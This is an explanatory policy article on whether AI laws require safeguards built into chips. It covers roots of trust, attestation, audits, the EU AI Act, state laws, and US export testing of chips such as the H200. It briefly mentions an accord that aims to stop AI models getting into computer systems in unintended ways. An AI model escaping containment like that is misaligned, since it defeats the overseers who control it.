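# Hardware requirements in AI regulation, and how a law could cite an audit of a chip

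## What does it mean for a law to require a safeguard in a chip?

Laws on artificial intelligence mostly govern models, the companies that develop them and how people use them. The few that cover hardware are mainly export controls, which determine where a company may sell AI chips. These are processors designed for training or running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H200. A hardware safeguard, by contrast, is a protective function that depends on the chip's own circuits or sealed components, and not only on software that someone can replace. A law could in principle require such a safeguard, and could also require an independent examiner to confirm that the chip has it.

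Interest in the idea comes partly from a weakness in existing rules. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. Export controls have a similar weakness, because they depend on knowing where a chip went after its sale but provide no way to find out.

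Whether a safeguard in the chip would fill either hole depends on what "in the chip" means, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### The chip, the layers above it and the companies behind them

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three main inputs: the logic, which does the computing; stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data; and the advanced packaging, which joins the two on a thin silicon wiring layer. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Its predecessor, the H100, has about 80 billion transistors.

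Nobody can rewrite a chip's circuits once the factory has made them. The layer above the circuits is firmware, the low-level software stored on a device that starts and controls its hardware. The driver comes next, and the server's operating system uses it to send work to the chip. Above the driver are the libraries that AI developers program with. The data centre's racks, network and building surround all of these layers.

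The distinction between circuits and firmware matters most to a lawmaker, but it is blurry. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's chips, notes that some of their firmware typically comes bundled with driver releases. An operator who installs a new driver may therefore also replace low-level code on the chip. A safeguard made of such firmware is physically on the chip, but the next update can change or remove it. A law that only requires a safeguard to be "built into the chip" leaves open whether such firmware would qualify.

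Different companies control different layers. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as its foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs), SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as assemblers and testers of the final products. According to Epoch AI, TSMC does the advanced packaging, and the leading American designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Broadcom designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). The finished racks go to cloud companies and other operators, and many AI developers use chips in another company's data centre.

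A law has to place a duty on someone who can carry it out. Only the designer can put a function into a chip's plans, the foundry controls whether the chip matches those plans, and the operator decides which driver runs and where the machine is located. For example, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a Michigan congressman offered in June 2026, would exempt fabricators from its chip security requirements unless they also design the chips.

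### Keys, start-up checks and signed reports

The root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds secret keys and checks everything loaded after it. The H100's root of trust relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon, so no later update can replace them. Some Nvidia systems also have an external root of trust, a separate controller made by the company Microchip.

Secure start-up, usually called secure boot, extends that trust to the chip's firmware. Each piece of firmware runs only after an earlier component has verified it, so a chip with working secure boot won't run altered firmware. On Nvidia's chips, the checks start with the external controller, if there is one, and then pass through three processors on the chip. Outsiders know this order because an Nvidia engineer described it on a developer forum. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* adds that the last hand-off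 happens inside the hardware, where researchers can't observe it. An examiner would probably need Nvidia's help to confirm that step.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware it runs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result, and the signature can be traced to the manufacturer's root of trust. A remote party can then compare the measurement with the one expected for an approved version. A match is good evidence that the approved version is running, but it doesn't show that the version is free of flaws. The reliability of the evidence also depends on the security of the device's keys and circuits.

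Tamper resistance covers the physical measures that make a chip hard to open or alter. Engineers distinguish tamper-proof hardware, which an attacker cannot defeat, from tamper-evident hardware, on which an attack leaves traces. Ansari argues that AI governance should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspections, because absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. That seems right, but traces only help if somebody checks for them.

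### Four things a law can demand

A hypothetical chip called the Heron helps distinguish the possibilities. A Californian company designs it, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, and a cloud company abroad has bought 4,000 of them. The designer advertises that the Heron runs only firmware the designer has signed and that it reports its firmware version on request.

The simplest requirement is a **performance limit**, which caps how powerful the chip may be. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, set one in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that the rule moved certain exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, provided that the chip's "total processing performance", a measure defined in the export rules, is below 21,000. Other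 parameters in those rules include memory bandwidth and the speed of the links between chips. A designer can meet a limit by leaving something out, so if the Heron scores 18,000, it is under the limit even with no root of trust.

A law could require **a built-in function**, meaning that the Heron must contain or do something, such as reject unsigned firmware. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, uses a water pipe to show two ways of writing such a requirement. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge. ("Performance" here means what a product achieves, not computing speed.) The primer recommends performance standards where possible because they leave manufacturers free to innovate. But "the chip must reject altered firmware" would let the Heron's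 designer do the rejecting in replaceable software, so it would not require a hardware safeguard. To require one, the drafter must either name the hardware or require the chip to resist an attack that software alone could not.

**A record of where the chip is.** Huizenga's amendment would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of each covered chip exported from the United States, with its location and current end-user. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which considers international agreements on AI, describes a more thorough version in which authorities would follow every new chip in scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. Such tracking is plausible because few firms make the essential parts. But serial numbers and honest paperwork could satisfy a record-keeping duty without any change to the Heron's circuits. Some ways of checking location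 use the chip itself, by timing its replies to distant servers, but the amendment would not direct the Secretary to mandate a method that needs physical changes to hardware.

**Proof by an outsider.** The last demand is that someone independent of the designer examine the Heron and confirm that it is what the designer claims. This adds nothing to the chip itself. The January 2026 rule already has a demand of this kind, which supports a performance limit. A chip bound for China must undergo independent, third-party testing in the United States "to verify its performance specifications", in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

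A lawmaker could require the same sort of proof for a built-in function, and a required function is worth little without it. If the law requires the Heron to have a root of trust but nobody independent checks, the regulator has only the designer's word. An outside auditor may have nothing to confirm except the numbers on the data sheet if the law requires no function. Whether any law requires a safeguard in a chip is therefore a question about built-in functions and outside proof, because speed limits and location records can operate without anyone opening a chip.

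### Five things called an audit

The word "audit" causes more trouble here than any technical term, because people use it for at least five activities.

In a design audit, an examiner studies the chip's plans and source code for flaws or hidden functions. An integrity audit checks whether the manufactured chips match the approved design. The two are separate jobs because different firms usually design and manufacture the chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) assumed a sound design and asked how someone could alter it on its way through the foundry. They point out that a single person with access to the files can swap one standard cell (a ready-made block that performs a small logical operation) for another from the same library, and they used such swaps to build a backdoor into a small processor. Reading the original plans would not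 reveal it. Integrity audits also tend to cover only a sample of chips, because the most practical high-resolution imaging destroys them.

A firmware review examines the low-level code, and its result holds for the version that the reviewer read. A performance test runs the chip and measures its speed or bandwidth. Going by its summary, the January 2026 rule requires a performance test, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote "performance and security" in a press release, and testing security as well would be much more work. For an on-site count, someone visits the data centre and checks that every chip is still there. Huizenga's amendment lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among its chip security mechanisms, so its definition includes checks done by a person.

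The Heron could pass most of these and fail one, depending on what is wrong with it:

| What is wrong | Fails | Still passes |
|---|---|---|
| The designer left a test command in the circuits that reveals the secret keys | Design audit | Integrity audit, firmware review, performance test, count |
| A foundry employee exchanged cells so that the signature check always succeeds | Integrity audit, if the images show the exchange | Design audit, firmware review, performance test, count |
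| The latest firmware lets an operator switch off the version report | Review of that firmware version | Design audit, integrity audit, performance test, count |
| The chips run faster than the data sheet states | Performance test | Count, and any audit confined to security |
| Sixty of the 4,000 chips have left the building | Count | Everything else |

The forgotten test command is probably the most instructive case. Every Heron matches its plans exactly, so an integrity certificate would be true, but it wouldn't help a regulator who wanted to know whether the keys were safe. The foundry's alteration is a problem for a different reason, because a Heron with exchanged cells still has genuine keys and could keep sending correctly signed reports.

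### The legal vocabulary

Regulators use the term conformity assessment for any procedure that shows that a product meets stated requirements. According to Carnahan and Phelps, somebody gathers evidence, somebody reviews it and decides whether the product conforms, and somebody issues a statement that it does. If the Heron's own designer issues the statement, it is a supplier's declaration of conformity. Regulators generally accept such declarations when a faulty product would do little harm, when penalties are suitable, or when they can remove bad products from the market. If a body independent of both designer and user issues the statement, it is a certification.

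Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. It covers specific tasks, so a laboratory accredited to test radio transmitters has not thereby shown that it can find an exchanged cell in the Heron. Certification may also include surveillance, which means repeated checks after the first approval. For example, the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to keep testing samples.

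The international standard that Carnahan and Phelps follow defines an audit as a systematic process of obtaining records and other information and assessing them against requirements. Examining a product or its design is inspection, and measuring its characteristics is testing. Most of what people mean by auditing a chip is therefore inspection or testing. If a statute required only an "audit" of the Heron, the result might be a review of the designer's paperwork.

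"Attestation" can mean three different things. To a chip engineer, it is a signed message from the device. In conformity assessment, it is the statement that a product meets its requirements. In Huizenga's amendment, it is a company's periodic confirmation that all its chips are accounted for. Any of these could satisfy a clause that requires "attestation" without defining it.

The remaining term is incorporation by reference, which makes an outside document legally binding by citing it. The Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018) presents it as a way for American agencies to rely on existing standards instead of writing their own. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), however, the incorporation covers only the edition that the government approved, not later revisions. If a rule cited a 2026 standard for roots of trust and the standards body fixed a weakness in it two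 years later, laboratories would still judge the Heron by the 2026 text until the agency amended the rule.

A standard exists before the rule and applies to every chip of its type, while an audit report on the Heron comes afterwards and covers only that product. A law that "cites an audit" would therefore normally cite the standard, specify who may examine chips against it, and require the seller to hold the resulting certificate.

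## Do any AI laws or bills require a safeguard in hardware?

None of the main AI laws now in force requires a safeguard in an AI chip. A voluntary European code comes closest, listing two hardware measures among the ways a developer can protect its models from theft. A developer that signs the code may use other measures if it can justify them.

A law can require a hardware safeguard, permit one as a way to meet a broader duty, or not mention hardware at all. Even if a law doesn't mention hardware, meeting a general duty to keep a model secure might require it in practice if software alone isn't enough.

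### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "providers", the companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market. A processor alone is neither a system nor a model, so the designer of the Heron, the hypothetical chip described earlier, takes on no duties under the Act just by selling it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. High-risk systems include those for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and those built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The attacks named in the article all work through the data or the model, and include poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components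 and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The general duty is wide enough to cover an altered chip, which could also change a system's outputs, but the article doesn't mention that kind of attack.

Recital 76, in the preamble, offers the best support for a hardware reading. It calls for security controls that take account, "as appropriate", of the underlying computing infrastructure. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty by itself. Article 15 also permits "technical redundancy solutions" as a way to make a system robust. Spare hardware such as a server would qualify, but it isn't a safeguard in a chip.

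The article doesn't specify how much security is "appropriate", or whether a provider's chips need a root of trust. Its second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage ways to measure accuracy and robustness, but not cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the security provisions for both high-risk systems and the largest models.

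Article 15 does not apply yet either. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI inside regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

The Act comes closest to addressing chips in its documentation requirements. For high-risk systems, the technical documentation listed in Annex IV covers the hardware on which the system is meant to run, the relevant firmware versions, the computing resources used in development and the cybersecurity measures in place. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must also state what hardware the system needs. For general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, Annex XI covers the amount of computation used in training, and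 Annex XII covers how the model interacts with outside hardware.

These duties only require a provider to describe its system. "Runs on eight Herons with firmware version 3.2" would be an adequate description of the hardware. Annex IV does not specifically require the provider to state whether a Heron would reject an altered version of that firmware.

### Why a computing threshold is not a limit on chips

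Article 51 looks more like a hardware rule because it sets a computing threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk.

That number applies to the training run, not the chip. Suppose each Heron performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. All 4,000 would then perform 2 × 10^18 a second and pass 10^25 after five million seconds, or about 58 days. Four hundred Herons would take about nineteen months, and the resulting model would fall under the same rule. The provider could also use faster chips, slower chips or a mixture. The article mentions hardware once, where it says the Commission may change the threshold to keep up with developments such as "increased hardware efficiency".

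Article 55 applies to models above the threshold and contains the strongest hardware language in the Act. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5*, it requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its "physical infrastructure". That phrase surely includes servers, and almost certainly the chips inside them. But providers can protect this infrastructure with fences and guards as well as with safeguards built into the chips. Recital 115 supports this broad reading, since it mentions servers and suggests both cyber and physical access controls.

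Article 55 also applies already. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Two hardware measures in the Code of Practice

Providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) lists security objectives and measures for achieving each one. Two of the measures involve hardware, and both protect a model's parameters (also called weights), the learned numbers that a thief would need in order to copy the model.

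Under the first measure, signatories encrypt stored parameters with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a standard component that holds a computer's cryptographic keys. The module is usually part of the server, not the AI chip. Some computers implement it in firmware, which the Code doesn't exclude. A developer could therefore adopt this measure with the ordinary servers around its Herons, whatever the Heron itself can do.

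The second measure is confidential computing, which protects parameters while the model is running. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual method, in which the computer creates an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and decrypts data only when a computation needs them. The protection is meant to hold even if an attacker takes over the operating system. The Code specifies environments that are "hardware-based, and attested", so a software-only version would not count.

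This measure would normally apply to the AI chip, because the chip holds the parameters during use. Nvidia already sells data-centre chips with confidential computing. The Heron only checks its firmware and reports the version, so a developer that wanted to follow the measure would have to buy a different chip. A European code for model developers could therefore influence what a Californian chip designer builds, though only through orders from the designer's customers.

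Signing the Code is optional, and a company that doesn't sign can show compliance with the Act in another way. A company that signs commits itself to the Code's objectives. It may depart from a listed measure, but it must then explain in its report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, how its alternative achieves the same objective. In the terms of the water-pipe example, the objective is a performance standard and the listed measure is a design standard.

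The Code therefore permits hardware as one means, but a signatory that chooses another must explain its choice. For confidential computing, a signatory might avoid even this requirement, because the measure applies only "as appropriate". It could argue that confidential computing was not appropriate in its data centre, so it had not departed from the measure.

The Code names a particular network authentication standard, 802.1x, and virtual machines for isolating models. It also includes two measures that resemble the chip-tracking duties described earlier but work differently. The first is a "secure internal registry" of every device and location where unreleased parameters are stored. A device is listed only if it holds those parameters, so a Heron still in its crate would not appear. The second is regular inspection of data centres for unauthorised people or devices. These inspections look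 for equipment that shouldn't be there, rather than the missing equipment that would concern an export-control officer.

Under the Code, signatories also obtain regular independent security reviews, as appropriate, if their own expertise is inadequate. They give any available reports from those reviews to the AI Office, subject to confidentiality. A reviewer might check that the developer has switched on confidential computing and configured it properly, but nothing in the Code requires the reviewer to examine the chip's design or take a manufactured chip apart.

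All of this serves the developer's interest in keeping its model secret. The measures on storage and confidential computing cover only unreleased parameters, so they stop applying once a company publishes its model. The signed reports from a trusted execution environment would go to the developer or whoever else it chose, and the Code provides no way to send them to the AI Office. Even if every signatory adopted confidential computing, the Commission would be no better able to check how many operations a training run took or where the chips were. Most proposals for hardware governance instead aim to let an outsider verify what the owner of the chips is doing.

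### Could "adequate" security require hardware anyway?

A regulator might still argue that Article 55 implies a hardware measure because nothing else gives adequate protection. The technical support for that argument comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. In its response to a British government call for information on secure AI infrastructure, it argued that traditional controls don't protect data in use and that people with privileged access to the infrastructure remain a risk.

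The group promotes the technology it was recommending, but its basic point is sound. A chip has to work on decrypted parameters at some stage, and software cannot reliably hide them from someone who controls the software it runs on. A developer that rents Herons from a foreign cloud company has this problem, because the company's administrators control the machines.

A developer that owns its data centre can instead vet its staff, lock the doors and monitor the network, which may be enough for many threats. Confidential computing also does not stop some attacks. The Consortium itself acknowledges that isolation does not deal with poisoned data or manipulation of an AI agent's memory.

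The Commission would also struggle to tell a company that Article 55 makes confidential computing compulsory, because its own Code treats it as replaceable. The implied duty is therefore probably narrow. It might apply to a developer that faces capable attackers and runs valuable models on machines someone else controls, and even then it would only require confidential computing. It's much harder to derive a requirement for location verification from "adequate cybersecurity", since knowing which country a chip is in does little to keep its contents secret.

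The case under Article 15 is even weaker, because many high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applications, can run on ordinary computers without an AI chip.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The 4,000 Herons would take nineteen months to perform that many. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for unreleased model weights. The statute doesn't name a hardware measure or set a minimum level of protection.

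It does, however, require those developers to comply with the framework they publish. If a company wrote that it would run its largest models only on chips with confidential computing, California could fine it for breaking that promise. A hardware safeguard could thus become enforceable even if no law specifically required it. The weakness is that a company can keep its promises vague.

SB 53 deals directly with computing hardware in one place, where it sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. That part of the law is about access to computing power.

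New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 called for reasonable "administrative, technical, and physical" protections for frontier models, the most capable ones. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. "Physical" protection could include tamper-resistant hardware, but a locked server room is the more natural example.

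### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties also depend on training computation, and a government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers of systems above that threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The Act addresses hardware mainly in a provision on government support for AI data centres. A developer could choose a hardware safeguard as part of its risk management, but the safety article doesn't specify one.

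Of the countries covered here, only China has AI rules that explicitly mention the security of chips. Article 6 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, encourages the use of "secure and trustworthy" chips, software, tools, computing power and data. This is weaker than the European Code's default, because a company that ignores it doesn't have to explain why. The Measures don't define a secure and trustworthy chip. The phrase often appears in Chinese technology policy in connection with reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, so the article may be as much about who makes the chip as about what its circuits do. China's labelling rules, which have applied since September 2025, require marks on AI-generated content whichever chip produced it.

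### The White House Accord

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, but President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: a company's internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

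At least on that description, the Accord doesn't cover chips, even though Nvidia signed it. The commitments apply to companies when they train and deploy frontier models, and the outside auditor examines the controls on those models. Nvidia could therefore hire an auditor for its own AI models under the Accord without showing that auditor any chip designs.

The commitments are also voluntary. Trump called the Accord morally binding, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the Accord's message as "police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to establish minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's report of a White House statement. Those standards could in principle include hardware. One of the Accord's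 aims is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways, and a developer might want chips or network equipment that help contain the models. But the Accord gives the companies no particular reason to include hardware in the standards.

### Proposals in Washington and London

An executive order of June 2026 moved federal policy further from hardware. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that agencies must develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Unlike a computing threshold, which at least concerns something that happens on chips, a capability test can be run on a finished model with no information about the hardware that trained it.

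In Congress, the discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* from Rep. Trahan's office uses the words "physical hardware" in its definition of artificial intelligence, which covers systems developed in software, hardware or another context. The wording follows a definition that Congress enacted in a 2018 defence law. Under this definition, an AI system built directly into circuits still counts as AI. The wording affects which systems the bill covers, and a court could not read it as a duty to equip chips with safeguards.

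Other proposals contain general security duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require frontier developers to secure their "whole development environment" against outsiders and insiders, test their defences regularly and share details with a government agency on request. That environment includes training hardware, so the proposal raises the same question as Article 55. The power to request details would help a regulator find out what protections the chips have, but the proposal wouldn't specify which protections developers should buy.

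In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI development. None of the five is a requirement for chips. Amodei also wants to keep export controls, but treats them as a separate part of the plan.

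Hardware would seem most useful for the speed limits, since a regulator can't enforce a limit on AI development without knowing what the developers are running. Amodei's outline would use embedded evaluators for this job. With access like an employee's, they could look at the training schedule and ask questions about it, which no chip can do. But evaluators can be misled, and they can't check a company that hasn't admitted any. A chip that reported its own use might help with both problems, if its reports were reliable.

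Any such bill is far from becoming law. Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that one proposed federal framework relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist, and that it could displace state laws before they do. That criticism was about assessing models, but a requirement to assess chips would face at least the same timing problem.

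Britain has no general AI statute. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and the government intended it to help create an international standard through ETSI, a European standards body. One of the code's principles is to secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, which is another general duty that hardware could help to meet. Although it is far from a bill, the call for information that the Confidential Computing Consortium answered is more promising for anyone who wants hardware in British policy, because it included direct questions about infrastructure.

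### The provisions side by side

The table sorts these instruments by the four kinds of demand a law can make about a chip. "None" means the provisions discussed above contain no demand of that kind.

| Instrument | Performance limit | Built-in function | Record of location | Proof by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None; the threshold counts training operations | Not named; Article 55 might imply one in some cases | None | None specific to chips |
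| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | None | Permits key storage in a Trusted Platform Module and confidential computing | Internal registry of devices that store unreleased parameters | Security reviews if in-house expertise is inadequate |
| California's SB 53 | None | Not named; a developer's own published promise could bind it | None | None for chips |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | Not named; general security duty | None | None for chips |
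| South Korea's AI Basic Act | None | Not named; general risk-management duty | None | None for chips |
| China's Interim Measures | None | Encourages "secure and trustworthy" chips | None | None for chips |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | None | None | None | Auditor for controls on models |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | None | Not named; general security duty | None | Evaluators for models |
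| Amodei's outline (proposal) | None | None among the five principles | None; supports export controls separately | Auditors and embedded evaluators for AI developers |
| UK cyber security code (voluntary) | None | Not named; general duty to secure infrastructure | None | None for chips |

The first column is empty because limits on a chip's speed are set by export law. Export law also contains the only current US requirement for outside testing of AI chips. The last column has more entries, but they involve outsiders examining models and company procedures rather than chips.

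## What must an AI chip pass before the United States lets it be exported to China?

An AI chip must be under two performance limits for its exporter to have a realistic chance of getting a licence for China. A laboratory in the United States must then confirm the chip's performance figures before it leaves the country, but nobody has to check whether the chip is secure. Most of the other conditions concern the buyer, the people who will use the chip remotely and the supply of chips to American customers.

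### How the rules score a chip

The Commerce Control List lists the American goods and technologies that may need an export licence. AI chips have their own entry, 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. Since October 2023, the upper tier of 3A090 has covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as less powerful chips that are unusually fast for their size. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to send these chips to China.

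The export regulations define the score like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the whole chip can perform. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what the chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. The formula multiplies by 2 because each operation is a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets normally count the two separately, so a reader can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length without doubling it. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. A chip typically works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the formula gives about the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

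A chip's advertised speed can overstate its TPP, because the regulations count only dense calculations, in which the chip performs every multiplication. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations a second. Multiplied by eight, that gives a TPP of 31,664, far above the January limit of 21,000. But that speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The H200's dense speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832.

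Mixing sparse and dense figures also explains a disagreement over how much better the H200 is than the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. TechInsights puts the gap at 13 times, comparing the H200's sparse figure of 3,958 with the H20's dense figure of 296. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a policy memo (Tang and Tran, 2026), puts it at about six. Dividing the H200's dense figure of 1,979 by 296 gives 6.7.

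The January rule names two chips as examples of what it covers, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Their makers' published specifications give these results:

| | H200 | MI325X | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 2,615 | None |
| TPP | 15,832 | 20,919 | Below 21,000 |
| Total memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | 6,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Memory in the package (GB) | 141 | 256 | None |
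| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | About 1,030 | About 1,020 | None |

Both chips pass. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, fails on both counts.

The MI325X passes by less than half a percent, which makes it look as if the Bureau chose the limit to fit the chip. The chip has 304 compute units, each performing 4,096 dense 8-bit operations per clock cycle, and a top clock speed of 2,100 megahertz. At 2,109 megahertz, its TPP would be just over the limit of 21,000. If firmware sets the top speed, as it commonly does, a firmware update could push an exported chip over the limit without any change to its circuits.

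### What the exporter has to certify

Paragraph (dd) of Supplement No. 2 to Part 748 of the export regulations sets out the conditions. It lists nine certifications, and only two of them concern the chip.

The first requirement is that the applicant give the chip's performance specifications: total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption. The applicant must also explain any change to these since the chip's launch and state how many units it has shipped to American customers. Under the ninth requirement, it must promise that a qualified laboratory will review every shipment.

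Two of the other conditions protect American buyers. Exports must not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau must also be no more than half the total that American customers have received. To send the 4,000 Herons to China, the designer would first have to ship at least 8,000 to American customers. Tang and Tran report that some researchers estimate the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s.

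The remaining five concern the buyer, its customers and its facilities. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, obtain a description of how the buyer screens its customers, and list the intended remote users from China and seven other countries or territories. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that the buyer won't pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. The applicant must also describe the buyer's physical security, under the heading "Security demonstration".

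A hardware safeguard might help enforce some of these promises, for instance by refusing to run work for an unapproved user. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead relies on what the applicant learns from the buyer, though it reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. Tang and Tran doubt that American officials can check much once the chips are in China. Companies can redirect chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company. Nvidia has software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but in February 2026 it appeared to work only on the Blackwell generation, which came after the H200.

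### Who may test, and where

The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and the expertise to confirm the figures in the application. No company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5", which includes China) may control it. The laboratory does not need accreditation or prior approval to do the testing.

The testing has to take place in US customs territory. A chip made in Taiwan has to be shipped to the United States first, because the more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of refusal. According to Tang and Tran, the chips have to enter the United States so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. The tariff does not appear in the rule. If they are right, the test's location has more to do with revenue than with the quality of the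 testing.

To keep the laboratory independent, the rule forbids it to hold a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the transaction, or to gain from the export except through its testing fee. These conditions are sensible but leave gaps. The rule doesn't expressly forbid the exporter to own part of the laboratory, and it might not cover the chip's designer if another company, such as a server maker, is the exporter. The Bureau is stricter in the preamble, where it writes that laboratories must be free of any ties to manufacturers or suppliers. But a preamble, like a recital in the AI Act, imposes no duty by itself.

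The exporter chooses the laboratory, but the Bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Every exporter that uses that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it names a replacement. The threat of disqualification gives laboratories a strong reason not to embarrass the Bureau, but no guidance on how to test.

### Which chips the laboratory tests, and what it reports

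Paragraph (dd) requires a review of "every shipment", which could mean every chip. The preamble supports an easier reading, in which the laboratory may test a representative sample. It also lets the laboratory choose the sample, which prevents an exporter from picking only good chips. But the operative text does not specify who chooses the sample or how large it must be, and a small clean sample proves much less about the rest of the shipment than a large one.

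The laboratory must be able to confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are each "at or below" the figures in the application. The Bureau wants to know that a chip is no faster than stated, rather than at least as fast, as an ordinary buyer would, so a batch of Herons that were slow because of defects would pass.

Confirming a maximum is difficult because TPP is a theoretical peak that real programs seldom reach. Suppose the Heron's designer declares a TPP of 18,000, which corresponds to 2,250 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the laboratory measures 1,800 trillion. The chip may be running at 80 percent of the declared peak, or it may be running at two-thirds of a true peak of 2,700 trillion, in which case its TPP is 21,600 and it is over the limit. To tell which is true, the laboratory would need to know how many processing units the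 chip has and how fast their clock can run. The rule doesn't specify a test method or cite a technical standard, so each laboratory has to decide how thoroughly to check.

If the laboratory is satisfied, it certifies that the "technical capabilities and functions" in the application are accurate. It gives the certificate to the exporter, who must submit it to the Bureau before exporting any chips.

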